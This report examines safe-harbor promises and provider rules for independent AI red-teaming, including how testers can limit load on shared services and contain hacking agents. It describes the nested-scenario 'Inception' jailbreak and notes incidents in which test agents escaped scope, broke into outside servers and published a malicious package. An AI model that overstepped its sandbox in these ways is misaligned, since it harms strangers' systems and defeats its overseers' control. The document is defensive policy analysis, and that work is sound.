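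HackerOne's guidance for customers is stricter than the statement. HackerOne says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that it can't withdraw protection because of a later disagreement. New programs on its platform get the safe harbor for ordinary security research by default, but companies have to switch on the AI version. Researchers need to check whether a program has the AI version before they start.

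The most explicit promise against suspensions is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The part on outside testers applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a group its drafters expected to include about 5 to 15 companies.

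Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models. This includes the versions with the fewest safeguards, with an exception for models no riskier than an accepted one. Companies also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing the results. Technical retaliation presumably includes suspending an account. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, which is about six weeks, or half the usual period in the 2024 proposal.

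In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability "unless expressly permitted". A provider could permit a disruptive test on a separate copy of the model, where it would harm nobody. But the wording would also let the provider permit one on the public service, and this condition doesn't require the affected customers' consent.

The protection covers evaluators the company has selected under published criteria. A graduate student who tests a model through an ordinary account would probably not qualify.

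### An approved test that slows another customer

Suppose a provider approves a university researcher's jailbreak test on an older model that runs on only a few machines. One afternoon the researcher sends many requests that produce very long answers. A travel agency's chat assistant uses the same machines, and its answers start taking 30 seconds instead of two. Visitors give up, and the agency loses $3,000 in bookings. The researcher stayed within the account's rate limits and didn't know anyone else was affected.

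The table shows how the researcher would fare, assuming that the approval didn't mention slowdowns and that the researcher otherwise followed the rules.

| Promise | Could the provider sue the researcher? | Could it suspend the account? |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Possibly, since the test harmed user experience | Possibly, for the same reason |
| HackerOne's statement | No, if the researcher designed the test to avoid harm | The statement doesn't say |
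| The EU code | No, since the disruption was unintentional | Not as retaliation |

Safe harbors differ on whether testers who accidentally disrupt a service for other users stay protected. The 2024 proposal tells researchers not to harm user experience but doesn't mention intent. Under HackerOne's wording, protection depends on how the researcher designed the test, so a careful tester who had an accident would keep it and a careless one might lose it. The EU code protects even a careless tester, as long as the disruption wasn't deliberate. HackerOne's standard seems the best of these for bystanders, because it gives testers a reason to take precautions without penalizing them for bad luck. IBM's safe harbor (2025) is stricter and excludes any test that impairs other people's access.

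None of these promises compensates the agency or stops it from suing. Suing the researcher would be difficult, though, because the agency would have to learn that a test had taken place, find out who ran it and prove that it caused the delay. US courts are also often reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses when the two sides are strangers. If the agency sued anyway, the provider might have to confirm that the research was in good faith, even though the agency is its customer, since both the 2024 proposal and HackerOne's statement include that promise. The provider doesn't promise anything more, such as paying the researcher's legal costs or any damages.

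The agency would do better to complain to the provider, which approved the test and chose the machines. The agency's contract with the provider still applies, because a promise to the researcher doesn't cancel the provider's duties to its customers. Depending on the contract's terms, the agency may get only a small credit for poor service and nothing for lost bookings.

The agency may not even learn what happened, and a safe harbor can make it harder to find out. Under GitHub's rules for security researchers, for example, GitHub may share details of a researcher's report with an affected outsider only after the outsider promises not to take legal action against the researcher. This makes sense for a software flaw, where the outsider mostly needs to know what to fix. But a bystander who has lost money would have to give up a claim before learning whether it is worth anything. A fairer rule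 for AI tests would let the provider tell affected customers that a test had slowed their service, and when, without naming the tester.

### Does a promise not to suspend make tests more disruptive?

A safe harbor could increase the load on a shared service, because a suspension sometimes cuts a heavy test short. If a provider would normally have blocked the account after 200 flagged prompts, a protected tester could send all 40,000 requests in the earlier example, 200 times the load.

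Abuse monitoring is a poor way to control load. It responds to the content of prompts, so it wouldn't stop a translation job that used as much capacity as a safety test. Rate limits and fair scheduling control load directly, and a technical safe harbor can leave both in place. The provider should also keep the right to pause a test that is slowing other customers, provided that it lets the researcher continue later and doesn't penalize them for the pause. The EU code probably allows this already, since pausing a test to restore service isn't retaliation.

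Pausing matters more when the test involves agents that can reach the internet. In the July attack on Hugging Face, every hour the agents kept running could have exposed another company's data. No promise from OpenAI could have authorized the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. HackerOne's statement says explicitly that it doesn't bind third parties, but a tester who hears only that the research is "authorized" might overlook this.

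Clear protection can also reduce the harm to other users. Testers who fear suspension have a reason to hide their tests, for example by spreading them over several accounts, which makes the tests harder to schedule. A registered tester can tell the provider about a test in advance without risking the account. The tester's colleagues benefit most, because the provider is less likely to shut down an account they all share.

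A technical safe harbor probably helps bystanders on balance if it leaves the provider free to limit load and to stop a test in an emergency. Without those two exceptions, it could easily leave bystanders worse off.

### Impostors, vetting costs and provider control

An attacker could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that an impostor gains nothing, because protection depends on following the rules and someone can check this afterward. That works well for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway, but less well for suspensions, because an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon needs to succeed only once. Registration makes impersonation harder, since an attacker would have to fool a university or steal a researcher's key. Keeping the filters on limits the damage further, because an impostor then gets more attempts but not an unfiltered model.

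Suppose 1,000 people apply, 10 of them are impostors, and reviewers catch nine of them but also reject 5% of the honest applicants. One impostor gets in, and about 50 honest researchers are left out. Stricter reviewers might catch the last impostor, but they would probably turn away many more researchers. That tradeoff could be worth it for access to a model without safeguards, but hardly for permission to test whether a chatbot insults people.

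The time vetting takes is a weaker objection. At two hours per application, 1,000 applications would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Anthropic already receives far more than 1,000 ban appeals, so a large provider could handle this. Delegating the vetting would save the provider money but shift the work to universities. If universities were held responsible for every misuse of their keys, cautious ones might approve very few applications.

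The hardest problem to solve is that providers control who gets approved. A company that selects the testers can leave out its critics, and Longpre and colleagues admit that delegating approval to outside institutions would be severely limited if companies worked with only a few friendly ones. Their own registration sketch could also have excluded the artist whom Midjourney suspended, because it checks whether a researcher belongs to a recognized institution. The EU code makes companies publish their selection criteria but still lets them choose the testers. An independent appeal for people without an affiliation would help, as would a basic safe harbor that protects anyone who follows the rules, with registration required only for riskier tests.

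### Do safe harbors change what researchers do?

There is some evidence that fear of suspension or lawsuits discourages research, but much less evidence that a safe harbor removes that fear. Longpre and colleagues rely mainly on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, in which researchers described delaying work, choosing less sensitive topics and sharing findings only with people they knew. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this sample is skewed because it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so the true effect could be larger than these accounts suggest. But the people sampled also wanted safe harbors, which could lead them to overstate the effect.

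The paper also cites a 2023 news report on a survey in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. This suggests that legal threats deter research, although X is a different kind of service and researchers could easily say this in a survey even if it weren't true.

Researchers' choice of models is only weak evidence of whether the risk of suspension deters them. Much of the red teaming that Longpre and colleagues knew of used Meta's Llama models, which people can run on their own machines without risking an account. But Llama is also free to download and easier to study in depth. OpenAI's models were popular too, despite the risk of suspension, partly because the company often didn't enforce its rules strictly.

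Longpre and colleagues call for more empirical work on the effects of their proposal. A provider that adopts a safe harbor could help by publishing how many flaw reports it received, how many registered testers it suspended and how many other customers their tests slowed down, before and after the change.

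## What do providers allow outside researchers to do?

Customers can usually test how well a hosted model does its job, but trying to break its safeguards often requires permission. OpenAI bans uninvited safety testing. Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks, but the legal safe harbor in its main bug bounty, which pays for reports of flaws, covers only weaknesses in its software and infrastructure. Neither company promises in its public rules not to act against a tester's account. In 2026 the US government also began to influence which outsiders could test the newest models, and when.

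### What an ordinary account allows

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", along with weapons development and harassment. OpenAI's summary of the November changes doesn't mention the bans on testing or circumvention, so both are probably older. The same policies allow "model evaluation and benchmarking".

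OpenAI doesn't explain where evaluation ends and safety testing begins. A school that checks how well a model marks essays is evaluating it. A researcher who sends 200 plainly harmful prompts to count the refusals could be doing either. If the researcher adds 20 attack techniques, the test becomes an attempt to get around the safeguards. The 40,000-request jailbreak test described earlier would therefore break the rules on an ordinary account, even if it ran at night and didn't slow the service for other users.

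The travel agency is in a better position. If its developer tests whether a visitor can talk the chat assistant into promising a free flight, the test attacks the agency's own instructions, not OpenAI's safeguards. Testing whether the assistant will explain how to make a weapon is riskier, because that tests OpenAI's filters too. The developer could argue that OpenAI invited such tests by recommending them in its guide on red teaming, but might only be able to make that argument on appeal, after OpenAI has suspended the account.

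OpenAI sets its rules on load in a separate contract, the services agreement for business customers. The agreement forbids customers to disrupt the service, get around rate limits or bypass safety measures, or to let their own users do so. It also forbids them to transfer API keys to a third party, so the plan for universities to hand out keys to independent researchers would probably need an exception.

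Anthropic's clearest rules for outside researchers are in its bug bounty policy of May 7, 2026. Anthropic tells researchers to avoid disrupting "any customer user experience". It also bans tools that generate a lot of traffic and denial-of-service attacks, which try to overload a system. The table compares this policy with OpenAI's rules.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic's main bug bounty |
|---|---|---|
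| May people attack the safeguards without asking? | No | Jailbreaks are outside the program, but Anthropic invites reports by email |
| Are load tests banned? | Yes, if they disrupt the service or get around its limits | Yes, along with tools that generate heavy traffic |
| Must testers announce a large run? | The usage policies have no such rule | The policy has no such rule |
| What protects the account? | A right to appeal | Nothing specific; Anthropic promises only not to sue |
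| Where do reports go? | Separate bounties for security, safety and biology | HackerOne for software flaws, email for jailbreaks |
| Do other customers come up? | Indirectly, in the ban on disruption | Yes, explicitly |

Anthropic's heavy-traffic rule protects other users better than OpenAI's, because it could apply to someone who stays within their rate limits. But it doesn't specify how much traffic is too much, so a researcher can't tell whether 40,000 requests in two hours would break it.

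Anthropic also requires participants to open their accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to every request. Anthropic says this helps it investigate reports. The name could also keep abuse monitoring from flagging a test as an attack, but Anthropic doesn't promise to use it that way.

Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" over who counts as acting in good faith. When Longpre and colleagues compared companies' policies in 2024, one criterion was whether a company gave up such sole discretion. In HackerOne's records, the AI safe harbor field for Anthropic's bounty is blank, so the safe harbor may be off.

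Google can impose a much broader penalty. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a Google rule that people who break its generative AI policies can lose access to those services and, after severe or repeated violations, their whole Google Account. For many people that account holds email, photos and shared documents, so a tester's family or coauthors could also lose photos or documents they need.

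Resellers may also become stricter about testing. OpenRouter already requires approval for red teaming. Since November 20, OpenAI has required any business to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models. A reseller that depends on this approval has more to lose when a customer's test looks like abuse. The travel agency doesn't need this approval just because its assistant uses an OpenAI model.

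The November rules also forbid people to supply the answers of OpenAI's models as training material for competing models, even if the answers came from an evaluation. A researcher who gave another AI company jailbreak transcripts to train its chatbot to refuse similar requests might break this rule. Sharing only the prompts would probably be allowed.

### Getting permission from OpenAI

OpenAI can grant exceptions to its usage policies case by case, based on who the partner is, what they want to do, what safeguards they have and what they will commit to. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, so a researcher with permission to test one kind of request can't assume that it covers another. OpenAI's disclosure policy for security research explains how to request authorization and which tests are in scope.

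For most outsiders, a bounty is probably the easier route. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for ways people could abuse its products. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text, for instance on a web page, that hijacks someone else's AI agent. The attack must work at least half the time, which a tester can show with a few dozen attempts, so the program shouldn't put much load on servers.

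The bounty also accepts reports of ways to evade suspensions or bypass OpenAI's controls on automated use, which ordinary customers aren't allowed to look for. If a test involves services connected to the model through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside tools, the tester must also follow those services' terms. This rule protects people who aren't OpenAI customers, but it would have helped in the 2026 break-ins only if someone had been monitoring the agents.

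OpenAI treats ordinary jailbreaks, such as prompts that make a model rude or get it to repeat what anyone could find with a search engine, as out of scope. It pays for much more serious jailbreaks, but only in private programs.

The main program concerns biology. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. Those accepted join a dedicated platform and sign a nondisclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. For the round that opened on April 23, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked them to find a single prompt that would make the model answer five dangerous biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first person to do so would receive $25,000.

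In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent program and doubled the reward to $50,000. It accepts applications at any time, and earlier applicants don't have to apply again. This is more convenient than the 2025 round, which took applications from August 25 to September 15 and began testing on September 16, so someone who applied on the first day had to wait 22 days (OpenAI, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025). The permanent program has no fixed start, but OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how many places there are or by when it will decide on an application, so a graduate student with one summer free can't plan around it.

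The account requirement may exclude people with useful experience. The researcher who had studied a Samsung television presumably couldn't have applied while OpenAI's mistaken ban was in place.

Even a popular bounty would probably not slow the service noticeably. If 250 people sent 2,000 prompts each, the total would only match that of the very large test described earlier. Other users are more likely to notice if the provider makes its biology filter stricter after someone wins the bounty.

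### Where to send a Claude jailbreak

Anthropic has often asked outsiders to attack safeguards before customers had them. An early program offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safety system. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later round for an updated version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Testing before release is best for other users because the provider can fix flaws and check for false positives before anyone relies on the product. By contrast, customers were already using Fable 5 when Amazon's report on it arrived.

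Anthropic opened a different kind of program when Fable 5 returned in July 2026. Security researchers can use HackerOne to submit possible jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking. Anthropic's two announcements of the program don't mention a reward, a waiting time or protection for accounts.

Anthropic proposes to use its severity scale to decide how urgently to respond to jailbreak reports. For the most severe, such as a jailbreak that criminals are already using against power grids, it says it will start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports day and night.

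The scale could put researchers who keep their findings private at a disadvantage. A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is already public. That makes sense as a measure of danger, but if the score also decides how soon Anthropic acts, a researcher who keeps quiet may wait longer for a fix than one who posts the jailbreak online. Anthropic could avoid this by grading confidential reports as if the technique were about to become public.

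Hacking jailbreaks for Fable 5 go to the new HackerOne program, while the main bounty's policy directs other Claude jailbreaks to an email address. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to the main bounty within three business days, but makes no such promise for jailbreaks sent to that address.

### Approved partners and the US government

Some outsiders, such as penetration testers, need a model's help with hacking but aren't trying to break its safeguards. Anthropic said Fable 5's filters would block such work until the company had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Project Glasswing partners can use Mythos instead, and OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak.

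Applicants may now need the government's approval as well as the company's. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarizes a CNBC report, sourced to two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration would have to explicitly approve the partner lists for both programs. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. But after the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a company might hesitate to turn down a voluntary request.

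The government has also expanded its own testing. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms.

### OpenAI's review of outside testing

On August 4, after tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular had reached real systems, OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside evaluators. The review would cover how to identify the riskiest tests and agree on their scope, and when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI said it would also set expectations for isolating the agents, handling passwords and keys, monitoring, and stopping a test that goes wrong, and establish a clearer procedure for telling people about incidents.

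Nearly all of this would protect people outside the test. If a tester has agreed in advance to end the run after any connection to an unknown machine, the owner of that machine is much less likely to have to change passwords. OpenAI also said it wanted to keep the value of rigorous independent testing, and nothing in the announcement indicates that it meant to reduce outside evaluations.

The new conditions could still favor large organizations. A security company can pay someone to watch a test overnight, while a university group with two researchers may struggle to. OpenAI could help by running the monitoring itself, since it has to protect the model anyway. The review covered only testing partners, so people who test through ordinary accounts did not benefit from it.

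### Did OpenAI and Anthropic withhold models from Britain?

Anthropic withheld at least one model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI, apparently because the White House asked it to. When Anthropic released the model in September, it said that only some US organizations could use it and that it was working with the government to give more partners access, including foreign ones.

On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had come out two days earlier. Kelly's article also attributes this to the White House, although its headline makes it sound like the companies' own decision.

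*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg and that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. OpenAI's case is less certain, because nobody has pointed to a public statement by OpenAI that it limited a model to Americans at the government's request that month.

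A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". According to Anthropic, British government testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement unless the Americans had finished their own tests first.

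The request didn't last long. On October 11, The Telegraph reported that the administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this privately. Reuters ran a story based on the same report, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but had received no immediate response from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic.

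The episode shows that evaluators have few guarantees of access. Companies give AISI early access voluntarily, so a request from another government was enough to interrupt it. The interruption could also have shifted some of the burden of testing onto ordinary users, because testers who have to wait for a model's release may share the public service with them.

### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

In December, a researcher complained that Anthropic had ignored his reports of a jailbreak that still worked. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, says that he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT center had found seven ways to get language models to give dangerous information, such as instructions for making methamphetamine. Two worked on Claude. He reported both, and Anthropic marked them as resolved.

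A few days before Anthropic went public in November, he tried one of them again. He says that the same prompts still worked on Claude and that even the simplest blacklist would have caught them.

A note from CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, independently supports part of the story. It describes this jailbreak, which its discoverer calls Inception. The user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, sets a second scenario inside the first and continues from there. Almost identical wording worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek, among others. The note confirms that Claude had the flaw, but it can't show whether the jailbreak still worked in November or whether Anthropic left emails unanswered.

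A report about drug recipes would go to the email address, and Anthropic promises no particular response time for reports sent there. The company also says it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

The provider may have had a good reason not to block the whole technique. Novelists often put one story inside another, so a filter for nested stories would block a lot of harmless fiction. Blocking only the reported prompts would have affected almost nobody, but it would have given little protection, because an attacker could get around the block by changing a few words.

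Still, if the researcher is right, "resolved" was a poor label for a flaw that anyone could reproduce with the original prompts. Anthropic could have spared him another round of tests by telling him it had decided against a fix. The link he draws between Anthropic's silence and the Claude agents that broke into outside systems is weak, because those agents were in hacking tests with open internet connections and nobody had to jailbreak them.

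CERT/CC's note also shows that researchers don't have to approach each company separately. One report to an independent center covered several providers, which is close to what Longpre and Appel proposed in 2025. But the center can't force providers to fix the problems that researchers report.

### Who should decide what outsiders may test?

Providers have sound reasons to want some control over outside research. Anthropic argues that whether a hacking request is legitimate depends on who is asking and who authorized the work. It also wants its own staff and partners to find serious jailbreaks before attackers do. Secrecy helps because a universal biology jailbreak would be dangerous as soon as someone posted it. The 2026 incidents also showed that even professional testers can lose control of a capable agent.

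Researchers respond that control over access also lets a company avoid embarrassment. Longpre and colleagues compare AI companies with social media platforms, where limiting researchers' access can prevent bad headlines and lawsuits while harming the public. Stanford HAI found in 2025 that companies' practices on independent evaluation were inconsistent, opaque and burdensome. Researchers either waited for access programs that didn't respond or risked losing their accounts by going ahead without approval.

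Complaints about NDAs are older. When OpenAI started its security bounty in 2023, it offered $200 to $6,500 per flaw, and at most $20,000 per researcher, but didn't let researchers publish what they submitted. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed the Amazon report, told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted" and that the best researchers refuse to sign NDAs when pay isn't guaranteed. The biology program also requires secrecy and doesn't guarantee pay.

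A biology jailbreak prompt should clearly stay secret, but it is much harder to justify keeping the result secret. A hospital that uses the model has an interest in knowing that someone defeated the biology filter, how long the repair took and whether harmless questions now fail more often. OpenAI could publish all of that without revealing the prompt.

OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing seems too broad for similar reasons. It covers both a student who sends thirty prompts to see whether a chatbot insults people and a team that runs hacking agents with the filters off. The student's test puts negligible load on the service and can't reach anyone else's computer. A provider could allow small tests like that from any account that announces them, and require approval only for tests that are large, involve agents with internet access or seek help with weapons. Anthropic comes closer to this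 by inviting jailbreak reports from anyone, but a researcher who accepts still has no assurance that their account will stay open.

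## How can testers reduce the burden on others?

Testers can usually help most by sending fewer requests. A tester who wants to estimate a single failure rate may need fewer than 2,000 attempts, when a careless tester would use 40,000. A smaller test also costs less and triggers fewer abuse flags. When testing hacking agents, however, containing the agent matters more than limiting the number of runs, because an agent can break into a stranger's server in a single run.

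### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model gives in to a certain kind of attack. The standard formula for the number of attempts is

n = z²p(1 − p)/e²

where p is the failure rate the tester expects, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the tester expects a 5% failure rate and wants to know it to within one percentage point, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 attempts. Getting within half a point takes about 7,300, because halving the margin quadruples the number.

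A pilot run of 100 attempts can give a rough estimate of p. Without a pilot, a tester has to assume the worst case, p = 0.5, and needs 9,604 attempts for the same one-point margin.

If the model doesn't fail in n attempts, the rule of three says that its true failure rate is probably below 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 30,000 attempts without a failure support a rate below about 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, while 1,825 support only a rate below about 1 in 600.

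The table shows what these tests would use at the prices and lowest-tier limits for Claude Fable 5.2, with 500-token prompts and 300-token answers.

| What the tester wants to know | Attempts | Cost | Time at the output limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate near 5%, within one point | 1,825 | $29 | 5.5 minutes |
| A rate near 5%, within half a point | 7,300 | $117 | 22 minutes |
| Whether the rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000, with no failures | $480 | 90 minutes |

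The 40,000-request test described earlier tried 20 attack techniques. Measuring the success rate of each technique to within one percentage point would take about 36,500 attempts in total, so a test of that size can be reasonable. It is wasteful if the tester will publish only one overall rate.

These formulas assume that attempts are independent, but repetitions of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repetitions and ρ measures how alike their results are. With ten repetitions of each prompt and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 40,000 attempts give about as much information as 7,300 independent ones. Using more prompts and repeating each one less often gives the same precision with far fewer requests.

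Small tests miss rare failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 1,825 attempts has only a 17% chance of producing that failure. Missing it hardly matters if the failure is an insult, but it could matter if the model gives weapon instructions, since an attacker can automate the attempts. A sensible compromise is to measure common failures with a small random sample and have a skilled person look for rare ones, adjusting their approach after each answer. That search can show that a failure exists, but not how often it occurs.

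### Ranking models with fewer questions

Testers who only want to know which models are safer can often cut their benchmarks much further. Most benchmark questions are little help in comparing models because nearly every model handles them the same way. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) introduced a method that picks each question based on how the model has done so far, as some school exams do. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to safety.

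One method assigns each model a safety level θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. The chance P of a safe answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). The method selects the next question with the largest value of a²P(1 − P), which avoids questions the model will almost certainly pass or fail.

The table shows how many questions the method needed to reach a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order. The last column shows the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen questions.

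| Benchmark | All questions | Questions needed | Saving | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 94% | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | Target not reached | 0.97 |

SafetyBench is the exception, because about 556 random questions were enough there, while the adaptive method still fell short at 3,000. Random sampling also did well on AIR-Bench with a slightly larger sample of 38 questions, reaching 0.93. A tester without special software can therefore get much of the saving by drawing a random sample.

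Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed short versions, which are easier to reuse and saved 80% to 99.8% on the benchmarks that reached the target. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) ended the comparison early for models that were clearly far apart, which took 32% fewer questions and cost 39% less than adaptive tests of a fixed length.

A short benchmark can rank models correctly and still miss a dangerous weakness. Six questions can't cover the 314 risk categories in AIR-Bench. The method also needs earlier results from many models (29 to 82 in this study), so it suits a leaderboard that tests every new release better than a one-off test. Spagliardi and colleagues did not try it on agents.

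### Account, notice and limits

Testers should run tests from a separate organization account, since a separate project within a shared account may not protect colleagues from a block. One account in the tester's own name is best, because using several looks suspicious. But a new account has low limits and no history, so it is more important to notify the provider.

A useful notice to the provider lists the account, the model, the dates, the expected number of requests and tokens, and a person who can stop the test at any hour. The provider can then recognize flagged prompts as part of a test and suggest a quieter time to run it. Where the rules require permission, the tester has to wait for an answer.

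Waiting for permission can narrow the research. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), the researchers had permission to test one company's closed models and asked several other organizations for permission to test theirs. None replied, so the researchers left those organizations' models out. A team that didn't wait for permission would have had a broader study, which gives researchers an incentive to test without it. Providers could remove that incentive by promising an answer within, say, two weeks.

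Advance notice can also make a test less realistic, since a provider that has seen the prompts could block them before the test begins. If the provider's rules allow it, the tester can announce the volume and timing but keep the exact prompts private until the test is over. Testing the abuse monitoring itself is harder, because warning the monitoring team would spoil the result. Penetration testers often handle this by telling one or two managers, who stay silent unless something goes wrong.

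The tester should also set limits that work when nobody is watching. A $40 spending cap on the $29 test would stop a script stuck in a loop long before it used up a shared budget. A time limit keeps an overnight run from continuing into the busy morning hours. A cap on answer length keeps a few very long answers from filling a small server's memory. But harmful material may come late in an answer, so the tester should count cut-off answers separately and not as safe.

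### Pacing and stopping

Testers should limit how many requests they have running at once, as well as how many they send per minute, because requests with long answers take longer to finish and can accumulate. Their scripts should also wait longer after each failed attempt. A script that starts with a one-second wait and doubles it each time retries six times in about a minute, compared with 63 times for a script that retries every second. Adding a small random delay keeps parallel copies of the script from all retrying at the same moment.

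Very slow testing has its own problems. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), a study of software that secures internet routing, limited its crawler to one request a minute, following the technical standard for that system. At that pace, a 40,000-request jailbreak test would take about 28 days, and the provider might change its filters during the test. Testers also can't use a slow test to learn how a provider's monitoring reacts to a sudden burst of requests.

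Testers should write down before they start what will make them pause or stop. The thresholds in this table are only examples.

| Sign | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% of requests hit the rate limit | Halve the pace | The test may be crowding out colleagues |
| Answers take twice as long as before the test | Pause for an hour | Other users may be waiting too |
| The provider sends a warning | Stop and reply | It may block the account next |
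| The margin of error reaches the planned size | Stop | More requests would add little |
| A jailbreak yields dangerous instructions | Report it and stop repeating it | The provider needs only enough to reproduce it |
| An agent contacts a machine outside the test | End the run and save the logs | The machine may belong to a stranger |

Response time is a weak signal, since testers see only their own wait times. The rule about the margin of error works only if the tester chooses the margin in advance. A tester who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good will tend to publish results that are too favorable.

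### Containing agents

After the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. By default, the agent works in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, and the tester checks the setup before every evaluation.

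The tester also has the model try to break out of its sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. Anthropic recommends doing this inside a second sandbox and telling the model to stop and report if it succeeds. The tester should then confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that can't reach their target often look for another.

Testers have to monitor every run live to the end, because a clean pilot run is not enough to rule out incidents. Irregular found that its incidents were rare and usually came late, often after hundreds of turns. By the rule of three, even 300 clean runs show only that the incident rate is below about 1%. Anthropic wants the monitor to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and to end the run and alert a person if the agent leaves its scope.

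Every prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope. Anthropic recommends writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone. It recommends narrow permissions, passwords and keys that expire quickly, and a rehearsed emergency shutdown. Built-in safeguards are still worth keeping when the research question allows it. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior in the incidents it reported in July.

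Fictional targets need names that no outsider can own. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" and ".example" so that nobody can register them, and an agent that gets online by accident won't find a real company at such an address. A capable model may recognize the name as fake, though, and behave differently. A more realistic option is to buy an ordinary-looking domain and keep renewing it. The names of fictional software need the same care, because the malicious package that Claude put on PyPI used the name of a nonexistent package mentioned in the test's documents.

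Blocking the internet also makes a hacking test less realistic, as Irregular has warned. Semafor reports that Irregular has nonetheless cut off access entirely until it has a new containment process. Anthropic decides case by case whether to allow access, depending on whether the tester can reliably catch and stop an agent that leaves its scope. The UK's AI Security Institute took about two months to make its promised changes and resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

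Testers can avoid some of this tradeoff by putting copies of the necessary websites and software inside the sandbox. Any service that fetches those copies from outside needs strong protection too, because OpenAI's agents escaped through one.

### After the test

The tester should cancel the keys, close the test accounts, remove anything the agents uploaded and report any serious jailbreak. The tester should also review the logs, starting from a complete list of runs. Anthropic discovered that its own first search was incomplete only when it was collecting transcripts for METR.

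*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents in which an agent acts outside its instructions. It recommends keeping the evidence, checking and strengthening containment before restarting, and informing the affected parties, the government and the public. Its definition of an incident covers only significant actions that nobody told the agent to take, so a scripted test that slowed a service or got colleagues suspended would not count.

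### Rules from older fields

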